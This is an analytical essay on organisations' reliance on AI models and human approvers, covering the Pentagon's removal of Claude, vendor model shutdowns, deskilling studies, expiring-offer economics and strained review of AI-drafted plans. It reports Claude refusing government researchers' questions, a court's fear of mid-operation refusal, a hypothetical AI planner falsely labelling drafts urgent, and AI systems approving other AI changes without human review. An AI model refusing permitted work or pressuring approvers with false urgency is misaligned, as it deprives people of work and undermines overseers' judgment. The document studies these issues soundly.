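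Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for military staff. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

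Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. He also said the two limits covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

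The department held that once the military buys a tool, the military's own standards determine how to use it. According to Axios, officials thought the boundaries of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were too unclear to argue over case by case with a private company. The department said publicly that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company's products from its contracts and that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

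Hegseth was claiming to have a good fallback, as any negotiator would like to. But a defence official admitted to Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass", and the threat to compel supply made sense only if the department needed the product. Judge Lin later made a similar point, that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it.

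Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation, and the military got six months to phase Claude out. A source told Axios that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted the announcement.

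### Seven months to replace one model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. Disconnecting Claude from each piece of software that relied on it and getting security approval for its replacement took longer. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

The users also had to adjust. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to check, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A hospital that changes planning software could have the same problem, since coordinators who know where the old program's rotas usually go wrong may miss the new one's errors.

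The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the order, and the US military was using Claude in the campaign. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

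By then Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had told senior leaders in a memo of 6 March that they could apply to keep using Claude for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). Only she could grant an exemption. CBS News reported that the systems commanders had to clear of Claude included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The people who ordered the exit therefore expected that some units might not manage it in time.

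The deadline then moved, as Breaking Defense found from internal memos in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date of the order | Who issued it | Deadline for removing Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies, in a nearly identical memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

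In the April memo, Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk but restarted the 180 days. The Air Force laboratory set an earlier date to leave time for the paperwork and asked contractors to report by 1 August everywhere they used Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense expected this reporting to be difficult. Software companies build on each other's services, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought from one firm sends requests to a model from another. Similarly, a hospital could buy rota software from a small vendor without knowing which AI model produces the rotas.

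Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, expected little trouble, telling the Associated Press in March that it didn't depend on a single vendor of language models for any part of its work. The company had an interest in pleasing the government, but its forecast fits the theory that a buyer with several suppliers can easily leave one.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors told the BBC, in a report Prensa Libre published in Spanish, that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran until about the end of September. Many of them spoke anonymously, and Michael had a reason to describe the move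 as smooth. Both accounts could be true if the last uses were outside Maven, but the BBC's sources described Claude as still in wide use.

The department confirmed to the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The confirmation came 220 days after the order, 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the revised one. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. Some use may have continued, because in November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor website, and he may only have been repeating the reasons for the ban.

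Seven months is an imperfect measure of how hard Claude was to replace. The department was at war, so it had good reason to keep a working tool for as long as the rules allowed. It also lost time to administration, as when the Air Force took until 21 May to pass on the April order. An organisation in a hurry might have replaced Claude faster. But few buyers have the Pentagon's budget or choice of vendors, and Claude remained available throughout the phase-out. A hospital whose vendor switched off its AI planner on the day of a dispute would have no such transition period.

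The department also moved from one AI model to others rather than returning to the methods its analysts had used before 2024. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreements to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. The case therefore shows how hard it is to change vendors, and giving up AI altogether could have taken much longer.

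Changing vendors did not completely remove the disputed terms. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted.

The evidence on whether the replacements do the job as well is only anecdotal. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Another official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home equalled four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

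Michael conceded that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", since any vendor might fall behind its rivals. That concern was unrelated to Anthropic's terms, but the department now wants several models, which would also make it easier to refuse a particular vendor's terms next time.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws to exclude it. Both cases were still running while officials and contractors removed Claude. Breaking Defense pointed out that a ruling against the government could have forced them to undo much of the work.

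Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day of the original deadline. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She noted that the department had continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic right after calling it a security threat. Her ruling did not require the military to keep using Claude, because nobody disputed that the military could choose its vendor.

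The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 8 April it had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in that earlier decision it weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

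According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate mid-operation and that people could die as a result. The majority relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused questions from researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin had considered the same kind of evidence and found it weak. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

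The majority also held that a product can be a supply chain risk under the law even if its maker means no harm, while the dissenting judge would have required malice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

The majority was concerned about a refusal by the planner, not by the people using it. Dependence on a system makes it harder for a buyer to refuse its plans, and also gives the buyer more to fear from a refusal by the system or its vendor. However, Anthropic had less control than this might suggest. Judge Lin found that its restrictions on the military were purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

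The dispute also affects contractors who had no part in it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that those who rely on Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge.

### When somebody else ends access

The Pentagon chose when to leave, but other customers have had to adapt to decisions they did not make. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls (legal limits on supplying a product or technology to foreigners) on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho.

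The effect of such an interruption depends on what the customer needs the model for at the time. Eighteen days would probably not matter to a hospital that had just approved next month's rota, but it could force one that was about to start drafting to find another method. The controls applied to two models in the Claude family, so a customer might have managed with an older Claude model, which would have been a somewhat worse planner but a much better fall-back than an abandoned spreadsheet. But a customer that lost access on 12 June could not have counted on getting it back within the month.

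Vendors also routinely withdraw old models. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models in its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warned that OpenAI would not redirect requests to a newer model, so any program that still named an old one would get an error. Versions that customers had trained further on their own data would stop working the same day.

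This is a small case of the hold-up problem, because customers who built on a model have to move when the vendor decides and may have to pay more. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini has four times the old price for input and 2.5 times the old price for output. Vendors charge by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or less. A business that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets back 200 million would pay between 2.5 and 4 times as much for the same usage after switching.

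| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini (old) | $250 | $400 | $650 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (recommended) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna (cheaper option) | $100 | $100 | $200 |

The business would pay about three times as much if it followed the recommendation, but less than a third as much if Luna were good enough. To find out whether Luna is good enough, the business has to test it on its own work, which requires somebody who can still tell a good result from a bad one. The change is otherwise small for most programs, and TecAdmin says replacing the model's name in the code is usually enough.

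A dispute over Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI, came closer to a real break. Cursor offers models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

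The 76 days were the longest notice the contract allowed, and OpenAI said it would not supply future models in the meantime. After the cut-off, developers could still have bought access directly from OpenAI at its standard prices and connected it to Cursor themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

OpenAI did not carry out the threat. On 12 November it extended access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its most advanced model, Astra. OpenAI said the agreement also strengthens protections on how customers can use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok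 Build access to its models* (2026).

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just bought. If so, both companies stood to lose from a break, and each could use the other's potential loss to get better terms. Cursor was also in a stronger position than a hospital with one planner, because it already offered other companies' models. Its users had no part in the negotiation and spent three months not knowing whether they would have to change how they worked.

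### Can people still do the work themselves?

An organisation that gives up AI, or loses it without warning, needs people who can do the work unaided. Some workplaces now discourage working that way. A US official told Vincent that staff may not bring a piece of work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, because the official wanted to force them to learn a new skill. Staff under such a rule will probably learn it, but they will seldom practise doing the whole job without AI.

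The best-known evidence that such practice matters comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

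Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%). This was about three points above their rate without AI in the same period (22.4%), but about three points below their rate before AI arrived (28.4%). A manager who looked only at the period after the change might conclude that going without AI was unwise. As with the hospital that reorganised around its planner, performance without the tool fell by more than the tool added. The comparison is only suggestive, because both three-point differences are small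 enough to be due to chance.

The main result has weaknesses too. Nobody assigned the doctors at random to use AI or not, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Patients could also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. If the drop is a loss of skill, it is surprisingly fast, happening within three months to people with years of practice.

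Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems, but so far they have mainly involved people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a trial they ran at Anthropic, in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for finished code. All then took a quiz without AI.

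The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI users finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their scores were furthest behind on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. This matters because people who approve AI-drafted code have little basis for refusing it if they can't find its faults.

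Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things, or checked their understanding as they went, scored 65% or more. These groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have scored better anyway. The quiz came immediately after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial interest in this result, which makes the result a little more credible.

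*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), a larger experiment in schools, found both a loss in learning and a way to avoid most of it. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a tutor version that gave hints their teachers had helped to design, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutor did 127% better.

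The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, apparently because they had been asking it for answers. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI, despite their large advantage in practice. A rota program that made coordinators attempt the hard part of a rota before showing them its own might similarly preserve their skill, but it would take up the time that the hospital bought the program to save.

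## What do deadlines and expiring offers take from the approver?

Staff who can still make a rota by hand may not have time to do it before a deadline. The deadline also stops them from keeping a draft in reserve while they look for something better.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the coordinator has a draft rota worth 60 points to her, and next week a rival vendor will deliver a trial rota that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. If she can hold the draft for a week, she takes the rival's rota if it is worth 100 and otherwise uses the draft, so she expects (100 + 60)/2 = 80. If the draft lapses tonight, she can approve it and get 60, or refuse it, wait for the rival's rota, and get an average of 60. The deadline lowers her expected result by 20 points without changing either rota.

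If x is the value of the draft, v the uncertain value of the alternative and E an average over the possibilities, the deadline costs her

E[max(x, v)] − max(x, E[v])

| Value of the draft | Expected result if she can wait | Expected result if she decides today | Cost of the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

The approver loses most from a deadline when the draft is about as good as the alternative is on average, because a week's information is then most likely to change her mind. She also loses more when the alternative is harder to predict. If the rival's rota could be worth 120 or nothing, waiting would be worth 90 and she would lose 30 to the deadline. A hospital that no longer knows how well its old spreadsheet works therefore has more to lose from a deadline than one that tests it every month.

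A deadline that hurts the approver doesn't always help the proposer. With a week to wait, the coordinator would approve a draft worth 61 only if the rival's rota disappointed her, which happens half the time. With a deadline tonight, she is certain to approve it. But she would refuse a draft worth 55, which she would have come back and approved half the time without the deadline.

### When an expiring offer pays

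In *Search Deterrence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2013) worked out when a seller gains from an "exploding" offer, one that lapses if the customer leaves to look elsewhere. The answer depends on how strongly customers want the product, because an expiring offer hurries keen customers into buying but loses lukewarm ones who would have returned after a disappointing search.

In the paper's main numerical example, customers' values for the product and for the alternative are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and looking for the alternative costs 1/18. The two effects cancel, so the seller charges 5/18 and earns the same profit whether the offer is open or expires. Only 20% of buyers purchase without looking elsewhere when the offer is open, compared with all of them when it expires, and the expiring offer leaves customers as a group about 6% worse off. A discount for buying at once raises the seller's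 profit by 13% and leaves customers only 2% worse off.

An offer can also expire without a stated deadline. Suppose the seller makes no promise about its later price, and returning takes the customer a little effort. A customer who comes back reveals that she found nothing better, and she has already made the effort to return, so the seller can charge her slightly more than she expected and she will still buy. Customers who foresee this never return, whatever price they expect, so the first offer is in effect the only one.

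To do this, the seller has to recognise a returning customer. A supermarket usually can't, but the supplier of a planner that logs every request can. If a coordinator puts a draft aside, tries the spreadsheet and then asks for the draft again, the supplier can infer that the spreadsheet probably didn't work well.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Armstrong and Zhou's model of two sellers, each gains by hurrying its own customers. When both make expiring offers, prices rise, customers end up with products that suit them less well, and the sellers earn less than if neither had done it. In Akin and Platt's model, banning expiring offers raises total welfare, but consumers strictly benefit from a ban on the opposite kind, offers they can return to.

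### How people respond

The customers in Armstrong and Zhou's model calculate correctly, but real people under time pressure might not. In *Take it or leave it*, Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) gave about 200 people shopping tasks in which six prices appeared one after another. In half the tasks, one of the early prices expired after either 4 or 12 seconds. When taking that price and continuing to search were equally good on average, people took it 55% of the time if they had 4 seconds and 69% if they had 12.

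They therefore preferred the certain offer, as cautious people would, but the shorter deadline made them less likely to accept. Their choices also broadly matched those they made between equivalent lotteries with no time limit, which suggests that an expiring offer works mainly by preventing comparison and that confusion adds little. The stakes were small and each offer was a single price, so a coordinator with hundreds of shifts to check could well respond differently.

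In another experiment, reported in *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets* (Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, 2018), human buyers were three times more likely to wrongly reject an expiring offer than to wrongly accept one. Sellers were reluctant to make such offers to people, but less reluctant when the buyer was a computer. If that holds outside the laboratory, an organisation that lets software approve plans could face more deadlines than one that uses a person.

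People may also accept the offer and resent it afterwards. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes experiments by Neil Bearden, Nelson Lau and Ilia Tsetlin in which 102 MBA students played employers and job candidates. If a candidate took the job, she and the employer each earned €80. She also had a 50% chance of a second offer worth €200 to her alone. Some employers let her wait to see whether it came, and others made her decide first. After accepting, she could raise or lower the employer's payoff by €40 at no cost to herself.

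Only 32% of candidates accepted the expiring offer, which makes sense because refusing it was worth €100 on average. Those who accepted punished the employer 55% of the time, compared with 10% for candidates who had been free to wait. If candidates who could wait always took the better job, an employer could expect about €56 from an open offer and €24 from an expiring one. Even so, 39% of employers set the deadline, as did 55% in a second study with more ordinary participants. People who would have accepted an expiring offer were the most likely to make one.

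A coordinator has no such button. She could hold the deadline against the supplier when the contract comes up for renewal, but that is a threat only if the hospital can leave that supplier.

### Approvals that people can undo

An approver can recover most of the value of waiting if she is allowed to change her mind. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested this in laboratory job markets with five firms and six applicants. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their quality scores. The firms' scores were fixed, but the applicants' became clear gradually, through three signals over nine rounds, so a firm that hired early was partly guessing at the applicant's quality.

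In one group, firms could make offers that lapsed at once, and acceptances were final. In another, acceptances were also final, but every offer stayed open until the end. In the last, offers could lapse, but an applicant could back out of an acceptance by giving up one point. Each group played 20 markets, and the results below come from the final five, when people had experience.

When offers could expire and acceptances were final, the first hire always came before the applicants' quality was known, and in 71% of markets it came after only one signal. In 77% of markets with open offers, no one was hired until all the information was in, and the same was true in 60% of markets where applicants could back out. With expiring offers and final acceptances, the best firm earned 16% less than with open offers, and the best applicants ended up at firms that were about 10% worse. The second-weakest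 firm earned 45% more. Total earnings fell only from 96% to 93% of the maximum, so the deadlines mostly moved value from strong participants to weak ones.

When applicants could back out after accepting, firms still made mostly expiring offers, but the offers had much less effect. A deadline on the coordinator's draft also matters less if she can cancel. If she can approve the draft tonight and lose only one point by cancelling next week, she expects (99 + 60)/2 = 79.5, almost as much as if there were no deadline. Similarly, more than 350 American universities subscribe to a resolution that lets a prospective graduate student who is pressed for an early answer accept an offer and then resign from it by 15 April. For a rota, the right to cancel is useful only until surgeons start to book holidays around the schedule.

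### The shutdown of October 2025

A shopper who refuses an expiring offer can shop elsewhere, but the United States Congress has no such alternative when its budget year begins on 1 October. Programmes without approved funding have to stop or keep running with unpaid staff.

On 19 September 2025 the House passed a short-term measure to keep the government open. Speaker Mike Johnson then sent its members home and left the Senate to act (Fortune, 2025). Senate Democrats wanted the bill to extend enhanced health insurance subsidies, which had helped more than 20 million people and were due to expire at the end of the year. In March their leader, Chuck Schumer, had gone along with a spending bill his party disliked and "caught tremendous blowback" for it (Michigan Public, 2025). This time the Democrats refused, and the government shut down for 43 days, then the longest shutdown in American history.

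During the shutdown, federal workers went without pay, payments to states and localities stopped, and the administration laid off workers. The administration also resisted court orders to fund food benefits for poor households and appealed to the Supreme Court, which kept the lower court's order on hold, as Missoula Current reported. Most of the people harmed had no vote on the bill, and the harm grew every week, so refusing was much easier for the Democrats on the first day than on the fortieth.

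The shutdown ended when eight senators from the Democratic caucus gave way. According to ASA's *The Longest Government Shutdown Ends* (2025), a trade association's summary, the bill funded agriculture, veterans' programmes and Congress itself for the full year, and everything else at the previous year's levels until 30 January. It provided back pay, reversed the layoffs and barred new ones until the same date, but it left out the subsidies. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said Democrats had secured a "guaranteed vote on a guaranteed date", but Republicans hadn't promised to vote for the subsidies.

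TIME called the result a major win for President Trump and congressional Republicans. Pfluger, speaking for the Republican Study Committee, told The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, that Democrats "gained nothing". His account is partisan, but Sprunt (2025), in *The longest government shutdown in US history comes to a close*, also saw "little political gain". The strongest counterargument is that Democrats could benefit outside the negotiation. NPR (2025) noted that if Republicans voted the subsidies down, Democrats would still have health care to campaign on in 2026.

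Reversing the layoffs was a weaker concession than it looks, because the administration began them after the Democrats refused. It made the consequences of not agreeing worse during the dispute, then agreed to undo part of the damage. A software supplier could do the same by withdrawing technical support during an argument about its rotas and restoring it as part of the settlement.

The setter model fits this case only roughly, because the Democrats could make their own proposals. It does fit the pressure that the deadline created. The agreement recreated that pressure by setting a new deadline less than three months away. A rule that automatically continued last year's budget would have removed the pressure.

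### Who set the deadline?

The budget year starts on 1 October whoever is in power, and a hospital's month starts on the first, but the proposer can still decide how much time is left when the plan arrives. A rota program that submits its draft on the evening of the 31st in effect gives the approver an ultimatum. INSEAD Knowledge describes a model in which a proposer does best by delaying and then making an offer that leaves no time to deliberate, but it adds that people may find this insulting and manipulative.

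Other deadlines exist only because the proposer announces them. Armstrong and Zhou collected cases from researchers who had worked undercover in sales. A vacuum cleaner company taught its trainees to say that company policy forbade a second visit. A home improvement firm offered a "first call discount" and said its salespeople had too many appointments to see anyone twice. These cases involve human sellers, so they show the motive and the method but not how often AI systems do the same. An AI planner could learn to call drafts urgent without intending to deceive, if its training rewarded approval and people approved drafts labeled urgent more often.

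Armstrong and Zhou point out that a false deadline is often profitable if some customers believe it. A coordinator can expose one by letting it pass, but this is a gamble. Suppose the draft is worth 70, and the rival's rota will again be worth 100 or 20. If she waits and the deadline was false, she expects 85. If it was real, she has lost the draft and expects 60 from the rival. When p is the probability that the deadline is real, waiting is better if

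85 − 25p > 70

which means that p is below 0.6. She should call the bluff unless she is fairly confident that the deadline is real.

If missing a real deadline would leave the ward with no rota, an outcome worth 0, waiting is better only if 85(1 − p) > 70. The chance that the deadline is real, p, must then be below about 0.18. Even if she thinks the deadline is probably false, she will give in when she sees a 20% chance that it is real, because having no rota would be so much worse than accepting now. A worse fall-back therefore helps a proposer who bluffs about deadlines as well as one who asks for too much.

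The coordinator has the most difficulty when the program that drafted the rota also tells her how urgent it is. The European Union has banned sellers from falsely claiming that an offer will last a very short time, but the ban allows deadlines that the seller enforces, and Armstrong and Zhou expect the ban to be hard to police. She can check some claims herself. The payroll office can tell her when it needs the rota, and a colleague can tell her what happens to the ward the day after. If the only consequence of waiting is that the program will withdraw the draft, she can ask the supplier why the program couldn't produce the same one again tomorrow.

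An approver can also keep a record of the deadlines she missed and what followed. If the planner always offers the same terms again after a deadline passes, it has probably been exaggerating its deadlines. But an approver with a terrible fallback will rarely dare to miss one, so her record will be almost empty.

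## How many AI-drafted plans can people review?

An approver can run out of time even when no plan has a deadline, because drafts may arrive faster than anyone can read them. The hospital coordinator gets one rota a month and can spend an afternoon on it. But suppose AI agents across a large organisation draft 120 plans an hour, and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one properly. That is 1,200 minutes of reading every hour, or full-time work for 20 reviewers. If the organisation has only five, they can read a quarter of the plans properly or spend two and a half minutes on each.

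In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of plans, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. Even 20 reviewers would be too few in practice. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model review as a queue in which work arrives at random. The average wait depends on ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 4 when 80% of capacity is in use and 19 at 95%. At 100%, the wait grows without limit.

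Hiring more reviewers does little to delay overload, the point at which plans exceed review capacity, if the number of plans keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. With a fixed staff, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until overload. These growth rates are assumptions, and the argument is about places like patent offices, where outsiders decide how much to submit. An organisation that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, though it may not want to if it fears that faster rivals will overtake it.

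Whether five reviewers should skim every plan or read a quarter of them fully depends on how many faults they catch in the first few minutes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer catches fewer faults with each extra minute. If a reviewer catches 90% of a plan's faults in ten minutes, they catch 44% in two and a half. Skimming every plan then finds about twice as many faults as reading a quarter of them, which finds 22.5%. But if a reviewer needs the first two minutes to work out what the plan does, they catch only about 13% in two and a half minutes, and reading a quarter is better. A rota with hundreds of shifts is probably closer to the second case.

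### What happens to the plans nobody reads

If five reviewers together read 30 of the 120 plans they receive each hour, whether the other 90 take effect or stop depends on a rule. That rule determines the outcome for more plans than the reviewers do, though it may be only a default setting in the software.

If unread plans take effect, the right to refuse no longer guarantees the approver at least the value of her fall-back, because she can't refuse a plan she hasn't seen. If unread plans are stopped, this amounts to refusing 90 plans an hour, including the good ones. In the first rota example, a draft was worth 70 points and the fall-back 55, so stopping 90 plans would lose up to 1,350 points an hour. If the agents draft ten times as many plans and the staff stays the same, 1,170 plans are stopped each hour and the loss can reach 17,550 points. The pressure to let unread plans through therefore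 grows with volume, even if the plans are no better.

Letting unread plans through is sometimes right. Suppose one plan in ten is faulty and a good plan is 15 points better than the fall-back. Stopping an unread plan is then better on average only if a faulty plan is more than 135 points worse than the fall-back. Once the fall-back has declined to 20 points, a good plan is 50 points better, and the threshold rises to 450.

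Patent offices have had this problem for decades. The US office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and they get less time with each promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the two researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. Experience might also make promoted examiners readier to grant patents,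 but it wouldn't easily explain why the extra patents were worse.

### Code review at one company

A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program, and their tools record these reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

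The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, the reviewers' work increased because there were so many more pull requests, assuming that the shares and the volumes refer to the same months.

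| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | about 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number without human review still rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, which suggests reviewers were short of time and not just careless about AI code.

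AI tools made up for the missing human review. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. In effect, a change could pass without any person reading it if another AI system approved it.

The share of changes that undid an earlier one did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its output probably grew faster than most companies' would.

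*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider sample, public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%, but it had already been unusually low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

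### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than colleagues do. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Most approval prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether people review them carefully. A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which may explain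 some of the low rate but doesn't obviously explain the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check.

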